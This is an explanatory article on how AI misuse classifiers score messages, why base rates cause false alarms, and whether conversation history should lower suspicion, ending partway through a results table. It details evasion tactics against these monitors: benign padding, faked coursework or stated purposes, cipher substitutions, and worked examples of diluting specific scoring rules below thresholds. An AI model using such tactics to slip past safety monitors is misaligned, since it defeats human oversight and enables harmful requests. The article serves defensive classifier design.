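# Using Conversation History to Reduce False Alarms in AI Misuse Classifiers, and the Attacks This Can Invite

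## How misuse classifiers work and why they raise so many false alarms

A misuse classifier is an automatic system that scores requests to an AI service, or the service's replies, for prohibited use. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude place these classifiers around the main model to keep it from helping with weapons, hacking and similar harms. Developers also train the main model to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around that training, so the classifier serves as a second barrier. Nearly all the messages it checks are harmless, so even an accurate classifier can block more harmless messages than harmful ones.

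### From text to decision

Some classifiers are guard models, which are language models that developers have prompted or trained to detect misuse. Anthropic runs several at once, each to detect a specific kind of violation, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Other classifiers are probes, which are far smaller. A probe takes the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes text and combines them into a score. The main model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

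Some classifiers read only the user's request or only the model's reply. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the input that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps, using a riddle about making "winter's breath" out of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The model's answer looks whimsical on its own, but read with the clues it is a recipe for hydrochloric acid. The paper's classifier scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring while the model writes, so it can cut off a reply partway through.

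The classifier outputs a number, often between 0 and 1, with higher values for more suspicious text. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through, and lowering it does the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues assigned a weight to each kind of error and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. They gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. This choice protects the general public from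 false alarms more than it protects people who work in or study security.

Many services use two classifiers in a row, one that screens everything with little compute and another that uses more compute to judge what the first passes on. In a month-long trial on Anthropic's live traffic, the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system passed on about 5.5%, and the full system flagged 0.05%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the first tier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then determines whether the reply is dangerous enough to block.

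When a classifier flags a request, the service may block it or have a less capable model answer instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer flagged requests and notified users each time. A flag can also lead to human review. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. A detection on ChatGPT usually leads to a warning or a block, but OpenAI also bans accounts in a small number of egregious cases. A service can tolerate more false alarms when the consequence is mild, such as a weaker answer to a homework question, than when a user could lose an account and months of work with it.

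### Four units of judgment

Suppose a user asks how soon symptoms appear after someone swallows ricin, a poison from castor beans. Message-level detection scores that question without using the rest of the conversation. The question could come from a student, a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, and the wording doesn't show which.

An exchange classifier evaluates the reply as well as the question. It would give a low score to a general account of symptoms, like one in a medical textbook, but a high score to a reply that explained how to delay the victim's treatment, even if the question looked innocent.

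Conversation-level detection scores the message, or the whole dialogue, using the earlier turns as context. A question about poison is natural after half an hour of nursing coursework on poisoning, but alarming if the user has just written about hating a neighbour and wanting to see them suffer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes this point about self-harm and violence, where an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

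The hostile remarks might also appear in a separate conversation the day before. Account-level detection combines evidence from several conversations by one user or customer. Anthropic does this for some kinds of misuse by summarizing individual interactions and then examining the summaries together, which can expose an operation whose separate steps look acceptable.

The choice of unit (message, conversation or account) affects both what a classifier can detect and how its errors are counted. A wrongly flagged message is one error when messages are counted, but it may also make the whole conversation or account a false positive.

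### Error rates and the base rate

Four quantities describe a classifier's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. The flag rate is the share of all traffic it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Companies often publish flag rates because they can count flags without determining which messages were harmless, which a false positive rate requires. The two rates are close on live traffic with very few harmful messages, but far apart on a test set where half the items are attacks.

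Precision depends on something outside the classifier, namely how common harmful messages are. This is the base rate. Take a service that handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. There are 100 harmful messages, so it raises 90 true alarms. There are 999,900 harmless messages, and 0.1% of them is about 1,000 false alarms. Precision is therefore

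90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

About eleven of every twelve flagged messages are harmless, even though the classifier correctly clears about 99.9% of harmless messages, because only 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful to begin with. A flag is still informative, since it raises the chance that a message is harmful to about 1 in 12, but that is weak grounds for banning someone.

Axelsson made this argument about computer security well before chatbots, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its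 ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He also expected operators to stop believing the alarms. Studies in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device that was wrong half the time.

Changing one assumption at a time in the example of 1,000,000 messages shows which of them matters most:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages caught | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
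|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 8 in 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 72,000 | 920 | 99% |

Catching every harmful message barely raises precision, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises it almost sixfold. The last row uses a base rate from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, which assumes that roughly 8% of real-world queries are malicious. At that rate, the problem of false alarms nearly disappears.

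So any statement about precision depends on a guess about how common misuse is, which in turn depends on what counts as misuse. Rude, fraudulent and otherwise forbidden requests may well add up to several percent of traffic, while serious attempts to build a biological weapon are surely far rarer. The figure of 1 in 10,000 here is only an illustration. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses the same number in a comparison with medical testing, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

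### How errors build up over a conversation

The example so far counts single messages, but people use chatbots in conversations. Suppose a service treats a conversation as flagged when any message in it is flagged. If each harmless message has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, then a harmless conversation of *n* messages has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

of at least one. With *p* at 0.1%, a conversation of 40 messages has about a 3.9% chance of a false alarm, and one of 200 messages has about an 18% chance. The classifier has not become any less accurate. It has simply had more opportunities to be wrong.

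Much the same thing happens inside a single long input. Kramár and colleagues tested several probes that classify a text by its highest score at any point. One flagged 1.1% of short, harmless coding prompts, but 82% when the researchers padded such prompts with ordinary code to nearly a million tokens (fragments of words). The design they selected for further work averages scores over short stretches of text before taking the highest value, which kept the rate near 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also smooth their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, because a single flag blocks everything after it.

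Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran into the problem while measuring emotional language in chats. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) they counted a conversation as positive if any message in it triggered a classifier, and they noted that this biases the count against long conversations. Their correction asks how often at least one positive would turn up in a random sample of *K* messages from the conversation. For a conversation of *N* messages with *m* positives, where *N* is at least *K*, the adjusted score is

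1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One positive in a conversation of 40 messages, with *K* set to 10, gives a score of 0.25 instead of 1. That is a sensible way to estimate how common a behaviour is. It would be a dangerous way to look for misuse, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer and could dilute the score by chatting about something else.

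In practice, errors cluster by topic, and therefore by person, rather than occurring independently. Kramár and colleagues prompted the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, but 14% of harmless short security questions that resembled attacks and 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 7% of the short security questions, but it missed 16% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash. Chemistry shows a similar pattern. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system that wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer of these false alarms at the same level of protection, so better classifiers may remove some of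 them without using conversation history.

When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer people but interrupt each of them more often. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message, 1,000 harmless conversations of 40 messages each would produce about 40 false alarms. If these were spread at random, they would affect about 39 conversations, or 3.9%. If they came four at a time in conversations about toxicology or network security, they would affect only ten, or 1%. The users in those ten conversations would be interrupted repeatedly, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

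Converting a rate per message into a rate per session requires knowing how long the sessions are and how the alarms cluster. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a ratio of seven to one. For heightened emotional attachment, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five to one. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% of queries for an earlier model. The first figure is up to a hundred times the second, but if alarms were independent, a 5% rate over sessions of 40 messages would correspond to only about 0.13% per message. The Fable 5 safeguards also covered much more ground, including most requests about biology and chemistry, and a flag rate includes correct flags.

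### Whether a harmless past should count

The users most affected by clustered errors have often explained their questions earlier in the conversation. For example, a nursing student might ask about ricin after an hour of coursework, but a message-level classifier processes only the ricin question. A classifier that also processed the coursework could apply a history discount, which lowers the suspicion score when earlier messages look harmless. If the discount went mostly to innocent people, the false positive rate would fall, and the table above shows how much precision depends on that rate.

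But users write the conversation history themselves, so someone who wants the information for a poisoning can first ask nursing questions for an hour, a tactic known as benign padding, and get the same reduction in score as the student. An attacker gains nothing by adding threats against a neighbour, and there is little dispute that such threats should raise the score of a later question about poison. It is harder to decide whether a harmless history should ever lower the score of a suspicious message, and if so by how much.

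## When a harmless history is evidence of innocence

A harmless history is evidence of innocence only if honest users are more likely than attackers to have one. Bayes' rule uses the ratio of these two likelihoods to update the probability that a user is an attacker. The evidence becomes weaker once attackers copy honest users, as spammers did to get past email filters in the early 2000s.

### How much a history should count

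Bayes' rule is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a flagged message with a history behind it,

final odds of misuse = initial odds × ratio for the alarm × ratio for the history.

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears when the user is malicious divided by how often it appears when the user is honest. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the user is malicious, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

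In the earlier example, the initial odds of misuse were 1 to 9,999. The alarm was 900 times as likely for a harmful message as for a harmless one, which raises the odds to about 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. Suppose that 20% of the honest flagged messages and 2% of the malicious ones follow what looks like nursing coursework. That history is a tenth as likely for a malicious message as for an honest one, a ratio of 0.1, so the probability of misuse falls to about 0.9%.

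These percentages are invented, but they show why the discount is tempting. About 200 of the roughly 1,000 false alarms would follow coursework, as would about two of the 90 true alarms. A service that cleared every flagged message that followed coursework would remove a fifth of its false alarms and miss only about two more attacks.

Attackers who discover this policy can also write coursework. The table shows what happens as more of them do so while honest users' behavior stays the same.

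| Malicious flagged messages with coursework | Ratio for coursework | Chance of misuse with coursework | Chance of misuse without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 20% | 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 100% | 5 | 31% | 0% |

Once 20% of attackers copy the coursework, it is as common among them as among honest users and no longer justifies lowering suspicion. If they all copy it, coursework becomes a warning sign, and a service that still cleared those messages would let through all 90 attacks its classifier had caught.

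The calculation is exact because the 20% and 2% describe flagged messages. Using percentages from all traffic would require assuming that, among both honest and malicious users, coursework is equally common with and without an alarm. That is unlikely, because nursing students ask about poisons, so coursework will be much more common among honest users who set off the alarm than among honest users in general. If only 1% of all honest conversations contained coursework, against 2% of malicious ones, the ratio would be 2, and the coursework would seem to count against the student.

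A classifier can make a similar mistake by treating every harmless turn as independent evidence. If each turn has a ratio of 0.8, thirty turns multiply to about 0.001, which would reduce the 8% to roughly 1 in 9,000. But the turns aren't independent, because one person wrote them all, and someone who has decided to fake coursework can write thirty turns almost as easily as three.

A service can estimate the honest percentage by reviewing flagged conversations. The malicious percentage is harder to estimate, because confirmed attackers are few and the discount biases the sample. If coursework clears a message, reviewers see only the attackers who didn't fake any. The service would also have to review a random sample of the cleared conversations, and in the example it would read about 100 for each attacker it found.

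Attack collections suggest that attacks often open with harmless-looking messages. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that scores a conversation's risk turn by turn. On the first turn, 86% of attack conversations received middling scores of between 2 and 4, because their writers had designed the openings to look innocent. By the second turn, 69% scored above 4. These are research attacks, so they can't show how often real attackers open this way.

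### Good words in spam filters

Spam filters once used the same arithmetic. A naive Bayes filter assigns a likelihood ratio to every word, multiplies the ratios and blocks the email if the product is too high. The calculation treats words as independent within spam and within legitimate email, so any word more common in legitimate email lowers the product, whatever else the email contains. Spammers learned to add such words, which is known as a good word attack.

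In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible. They trained both on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later emails received by different users. Both filters had a false positive rate of 10%, which the researchers attributed partly to labelling mistakes.

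Random dictionary words made the emails look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but the attacker needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Choosing words that were common in ordinary text and rare in spam worked better. With the right source of ordinary text, the attacker needed only 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, and never had to test the filter.

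Spammers who could send test emails did even better. They started with one email that the filter accepted and one that it blocked. They changed the accepted email one word at a time until the filter blocked it, which gave them an email just over the threshold. They added dictionary words to this email one at a time and kept each word that got it through. A longer version of the procedure found the most effective of these words.

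| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes | Test emails | Words needed against maximum entropy | Test emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, yet nine words could defeat it. Its large weights on some innocent words improved its accuracy on ordinary email but gave attackers more to exploit. A misuse classifier chosen for its accuracy on ordinary conversations could have the same weakness.

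Lowd and Meek considered several remedies and found only frequent retraining effective. In their experiment, the attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the word list. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on some of the disguised emails, and the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, because the good words now appeared in spam too and were no longer evidence of legitimate email. They also considered having a filter look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in plausible paragraphs. If the filter instead gave inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, a spammer could send more tests and average the results.

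That test used the same word lists before and after retraining, so its result depends on the filter adapting faster than spammers find new words. The filter also had plenty of spam to learn from, since most email was spam by then. A service looking for rare attempts to build weapons would have far fewer confirmed cases.

Another remedy is to ignore evidence that an attacker could guess. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral and trust only the words in a particular person's vocabulary that an outsider is unlikely to guess. In a chatbot conversation, generic coursework would then not count as evidence of innocence. Details that are hard to invent might still count, but a service would need some way to check them.

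Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a game. Their attacker gains a fixed amount from each spam email that gets through and loses some with each change, so it stops when the changes would lose more than success would gain. They tested this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each, the filter missed all 481.

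They then built a filter that accounts for the attacker's disguises. For each email, it calculates which spam emails the attacker would have disguised to look like that one, and adds their probabilities to the evidence for spam. In the coursework example, this means using the ratio that applies after attackers have started copying. The new filter missed 93 spam emails and raised no false alarms, whereas the ordinary filter had raised two. The researchers explain that the attacker rarely sends undisguised spam, so an email without added good words is more likely to be innocent. The last row of the coursework table shows the same effect.

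This success depended on each side knowing the other's costs and on the attacker not expecting the filter to adapt. Lowd and Meek considered these assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, the contest never settled. Words that spammers used heavily stopped looking innocent to the filter, so spammers dropped them, and the words began to look innocent again. A service that kept re-estimating the value of a coursework history as evidence could end up in the same cycle.

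The effort needed to fake a history still matters, because a history that is hard to fake can stay informative for longer. A spammer can add twenty extra words with very little effort. Faking an hour of nursing questions takes somewhat more, but a language model could write them in seconds, and someone planning a poisoning has more at stake than a spammer sending one email.

### Context that fixes meaning and context that vouches

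Harmless context can also hide attacks on computers. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, a detector that learns which short sequences of a program's requests to the operating system are normal and raises an alarm when it finds unfamiliar ones. They reduced an existing attack on a file server to eight essential requests and wrote software to find harmless requests to place between them. The resulting attack contained more than a hundred padding requests and no unfamiliar sequences. They checked it against the detector's record of normal behaviour but didn't run it on a protected machine.

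Padding couldn't disguise three requests in the original attack because the server's normal activity never led to them. The researchers had to find another way to cause similar damage. They advised keeping the definition of "normal" as narrow as possible and examining the details of each request. The detector recorded that a program had opened a file but not which file, so it couldn't distinguish reading a standard library from changing the password file.

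A misuse classifier can similarly judge either whether a message fits the conversation or what the message would accomplish. Suppose a user asks, "How much would be lethal?" The question is alarming on its own, but after a conversation about a dog that has eaten chocolate, it means "How much chocolate would kill a dog?" The history changes the reply because it changes what the message means. An attacker who made up the dog would still learn only how much chocolate is dangerous to dogs.

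The nursing coursework, by contrast, is evidence only about who is asking. It makes the sender more likely to be a student, but a question about how soon ricin causes symptoms means the same thing with or without it. An attacker who fakes the coursework gets the same answer a student would.

The expected harm from a reply is roughly the probability that the user is malicious multiplied by the damage the reply would allow. History that vouches for the user lowers the probability, but attackers can make that estimate wrong by copying honest users. History that clarifies what the request means lowers the damage, whoever is asking. A classifier can test which kind of history it is relying on by assuming that everything the user has said about themselves is false. If the reply would still be harmless, the classifier can safely lower its risk estimate. Otherwise, the lower estimate depends on the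 user's honesty.

False statements of purpose fail this test. "I'm a toxicologist" and "this is for a novel" appear to explain what a message means, but if the reply contains the same instructions either way, they only offer a reason to trust the user. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) list repeated claims that a request is "hypothetical" or "for research" among the tactics that can gradually lead a model from refusing to helping. They also warn that systems usually treat earlier messages as trusted context, even though the user may have written them to mislead. A stated purpose deserves more weight when it changes the reply. For example, a novelist may need a frightened character and a plausible hospital scene, and the model can write both without including a working method.

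Even when the conversation really does change what a request means, the reply can still be dangerous. If a user asks for code to break into "my own test server", the conversation makes clear which computer they mean, but the code may work equally well on someone else's. A dose calculated for a large animal may be useful to someone planning to harm a person. Earlier turns can also make a dangerous request look harmless by giving ordinary words a hidden meaning, as in the riddle about hydrochloric acid. Checking the reply together with the conversation helps in all these cases, because the classifier can judge what the user would receive.

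### Combining scores from separate turns

Many systems score each turn separately and then combine the scores. Earlier turns can't clarify what a later message means in these systems, because the later message is scored without them. If harmless turns lower the combined score, they do so only as evidence that the user is trustworthy.

The effect of a harmless history depends on the rule for combining the turns' scores. The table shows four rules applied to turns scored between 0 and 1. The decaying average gives half its weight to the latest turn and half to the previous average, so a turn's weight halves with each new turn.

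| Rule | Nine turns at 0.1, then one at 0.9 | Ninety turns at 0.1, then one at 0.9 | Ten turns at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Running sum | 1.8 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Decaying average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An attacker can push the mean as close to 0.1 as they like by adding harmless turns. The same dilution keeps false alarms rare in long conversations, where one mistaken score hardly changes the mean.

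Taking the maximum score across turns is a monotone rule, meaning that harmless turns can't lower the result. False alarms therefore build up over long conversations. The rule also doesn't help the nursing student, because her ricin question gets the same score with or without the coursework.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring a conversation with a detector that uses signals computed inside the language model. One takes the highest single-turn score, and the other gives one score to all the user's turns joined together. The test data were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the detector ranked a random attack above a random ordinary conversation 81% of the time using the highest single-turn score and 74% using the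 joined text. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 51% of attacks using the highest single-turn score and 32% using the joined text.

The researchers attribute the difference to dilution by harmless turns. But with Qwen2.5, another small model, the order reversed, with 56% for the highest turn and 59% for the joined text. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence for either method. The highest turn was also no better than guessing on Llama when Sheta and colleagues tried attacks that approach the harmful subject gradually, since no single message in such an attack needs to look dangerous. Any of these rules also needs a realistic threshold. With the joined text, a threshold that flagged 15% of artificial harmless chats flagged 91% of real harmless chats.

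Dilution causes trouble in other tasks too. *DataShield* (2026) describes a system that hides risky passages in training data, and compares ways of combining the scores of individual tokens. On one safety measure, where lower is better, a model trained on the filtered data scored 25.8 with the mean, 16.5 with the sum and 12.1 with the maximum. The maximum did best on all four models in the comparison. According to the paper, the mean can obscure a short risky passage in a long harmless one, while the sum can give too much priority to long passages.

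The table shows that a running sum of conversation scores has the same problem. Eighteen harmless turns at 0.1 add up to 1.8, the same total as nine harmless turns followed by a dangerous one. But the sum does reflect persistence, because it rises with each of the ten turns at 0.5, while the other rules stay at 0.5.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a version that corrects for length, called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It converts each risk score to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. It adds the result to a running total, and sets the total back to zero whenever it would become negative:

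new total = max(0, old total + log-odds of this turn − harmless average).

Ordinary turns therefore add almost nothing, however many there are. The floor at zero also stops an attacker from using early harmless turns to offset a later suspicious one. If a typical harmless turn scores 0.1, a turn at 0.9 adds about 4.4 to the total, even after a hundred turns at 0.01. Without the floor, each turn at 0.01 would subtract about 2.4, so two of them would more than cancel the later turn at 0.9. Harmless turns that come after the suspicious one can still offset it, even with the floor. If 4.4 isn't enough to trigger an alarm, two turns at 0.01 will return the total to zero.

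In tests on multi-turn attacks, Yan and colleagues found that removing the running total raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8% and the share of attacks caught from 88.7% to 93.8%. Using the total therefore reduced false alarms but let more attacks through. Because they removed the whole total, we can't tell how much the floor contributed. A false positive rate of 7.9% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the harmless conversations in this test were unusually difficult to classify because a language model had written them on the same topics as the attacks.

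A decaying average also limits dilution, because old turns barely count. In the table, ninety harmless turns protect the attacker no better than nine. But the average turns a single score of 0.9 into 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 would miss it. A second consecutive turn at 0.9 would raise the average to 0.7 and trigger the alarm. Waiting for a second high score reduces false alarms from isolated mistakes, but the model may already have answered the first dangerous request. Mishra and colleagues point out that attackers can also place harmless turns between suspicious ones so that the earlier evidence counts for less. Kramár and colleagues describe probes that apply a decaying average to tokens and keep the highest value it reaches, so later text can't lower it.

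Some systems combine several rules. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that a weighted average can't account for persistence, because if every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are two turns or twenty. Corll's system instead takes the highest turn score, adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, and adds more for varied or escalating tactics. The system blocks a conversation when the total reaches 0.7. On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, it caught 90.8% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1.2%. Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories his detector looks for, which made them easier to catch.

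Adding harmless turns doesn't change the highest score in this formula, but it lowers the share of suspicious turns. Among the 54 attacks that the system missed, Corll found 15 in which harmless opening turns had lowered that share. A conversation made up of only four turns, each scoring 0.5 for the same tactic, gets a total of 0.95. If the attacker puts six harmless turns in front of them, the share falls to 40% and the total to 0.68, just below the threshold.

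## Tests on labelled conversations: does reading the history reduce errors?

Researchers test whether reading the earlier turns makes a detector more accurate by running it twice on the same labelled conversations, once with only the current turn and once with the earlier turns included. The results are mixed. In one test, history reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. In another, its main effect was to reduce false alarms but increase missed attacks, and in a third it made a widely used guard model perform much worse.

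### A test where history reduced both errors

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, report the clearest gain. Their detector starts with an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, like the coordinates of a point. They train the encoder on pairs of labelled texts to place texts with the same label close together and harmful texts far from harmless ones. They then group the harmful and harmless points into separate clusters and call the centre of each cluster a prototype.

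To score a new text, the detector measures its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and to the nearest harmless prototype, *d*_b. The score is

exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / [exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*_b/*T*)],

where *T* controls how sharply the score responds to a difference between the two distances. A text equally far from both prototypes scores 0.5, and the score rises as the harmful prototype gets relatively closer.

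Qiu and Li tested the detector on 896 conversations from TomGibbs, a public collection that contains only the users' turns. Of these, 568 were attacks and 168 were completely harmless. The other 160 were "semi-benign", meaning they contained toxic or alarming words but had harmless goals. In both runs, a conversation counted as flagged if the detector flagged it at any turn.

Reading all the user's turns so far, instead of only the current one, reduced the share of harmless conversations the detector flagged from 51.2% to 22.0%, and the share of attacks it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. False alarms on the completely harmless conversations fell from 48 to none. On the semi-benign ones, which use alarming words for a harmless purpose, false alarms fell from 120 to 72, so 45% of these conversations would still have been stopped.

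TomGibbs is an unusually favourable case for reading history, because its attacks use word-substitution ciphers. A user might tell the model that "umbrella" means "bomb" and later ask how to build an umbrella. The later question looks harmless unless the detector also reads the turn that defines the code. Most dangerous requests don't need decoding, so history may help less with them.

The choice of threshold also favoured the run that read the history. Qiu and Li chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on complete prompts, which put the whole request into one message. By the last turn, the history contains roughly the same material as a complete prompt, while a single turn contains only part of it. A threshold chosen for single turns might have removed some of the false alarms in the current-turn run.

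The threshold wasn't perfectly suited to the replay with history either. When the detector scored each complete prompt once, it flagged 11.0% of the harmless ones, half the rate in the replay, and missed 9.9% of attacks, compared with 4.2% in the replay. Both differences would be expected because the replay gave the detector several chances to flag each conversation.

For comparison, Qiu and Li trained an ordinary classifier on the same encoder's output. It did well on complete prompts, flagging 10.7% of the harmless ones and missing 1.2% of the attacks. In the replay it flagged every conversation, with or without history, so its main result doesn't show whether history helps.

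More evidence comes from earlier versions of the encoder. After the initial training, Qiu and Li ran five further rounds that separated different kinds of harmful text from one another, and they repeated the replay after each round. The prototype detector gave these results:

| Training round | Harmless flagged, current turn | Harmless flagged, with history | Attacks missed, current turn | Attacks missed, with history |
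|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 18.3% | 17.3% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 24.4% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 22.0% | 6.3% | 4.2% |

On this collection, reading the history lowered the false positive rate in every round, but it raised the share of missed attacks in two. The main result comes from round five, which also had the highest accuracy with history. In round four, the only round in which the ordinary classifier didn't flag everything, history cut the false positive rate from 80.5% to 30.5% but raised the share of missed attacks from zero to 1.9%.

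### One score for the whole conversation

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking 2,400 conversations, roughly half of them attacks. One scores each turn alone and flags the conversation if any turn looks malicious. The other joins all the turns and scores them once.

Hassan and colleagues' own system, BAGEL, is a set of nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single prompts. It averages the scores of one or more classifiers picked at random. The researchers set each classifier's threshold on single prompts, choosing the value with the highest F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught. They also tested OpenAI's moderation service and ShieldGemma, a guard model. They call the share of attacks a detector misses the "attack success rate",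 although it doesn't measure whether a chatbot would have complied.

| Detector | Harmless flagged, turn by turn | Harmless flagged, whole conversation | Attacks missed, turn by turn | Attacks missed, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, one classifier | 86.2% | 59.3% | 11.7% | 23.2% |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | 89.4% | 74.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | 59.7% | 50.8% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
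| OpenAI moderation | 23.9% | 6.2% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.6% | 10.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% |

Scoring the whole conversation reduced false alarms for every detector, but it reduced missed attacks only for the full set of nine classifiers. For OpenAI's service, false alarms fell by 17.7 percentage points and missed attacks rose by the same amount. A higher threshold might have produced a similar trade-off without any history. The trade-off was better for the single BAGEL classifier, whose false alarms fell by 26.9 points while missed attacks rose by 11.5 points.

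Some of the drop in false alarms probably comes from scoring less often rather than from understanding context, because a detector that scores the whole conversation once can raise only one false alarm. Qiu and Li avoided this problem by checking at every turn in both runs.

BAGEL was also at a disadvantage in the whole-conversation test because its classifiers accept at most 512 tokens. Hassan and colleagues had to cut longer conversations to fit, and the detector would miss an attack if the cut removed the harmful request. At these thresholds, every BAGEL version flagged more than half of the harmless conversations, so none would be usable on ordinary traffic.

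### More missed attacks at the same false positive rate

A fairer comparison gives each version of a detector its own threshold, so that both flag the same share of harmless conversations, and then counts the attacks each one misses. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) did this in *Conf-Guard* with the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, a one-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, and allowed it to stop 5% of harmless conversations.

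In four test collections, one language model attacked another using 13 strategies. Gemini models played both roles in two of these collections, and GPT models played both in the other two. The model under attack either behaved normally or had instructions to comply more readily. Two further collections combined attacks written by people with harmless conversations from WildChat. The guard judged each reply before the user could see it, and an attack counted as missed if a harmful reply got through.

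| Attacks | Model under attack | Missed without history | Missed with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Normal | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| Gemini | More compliant | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT | Normal | 22.1% | 42.8% |
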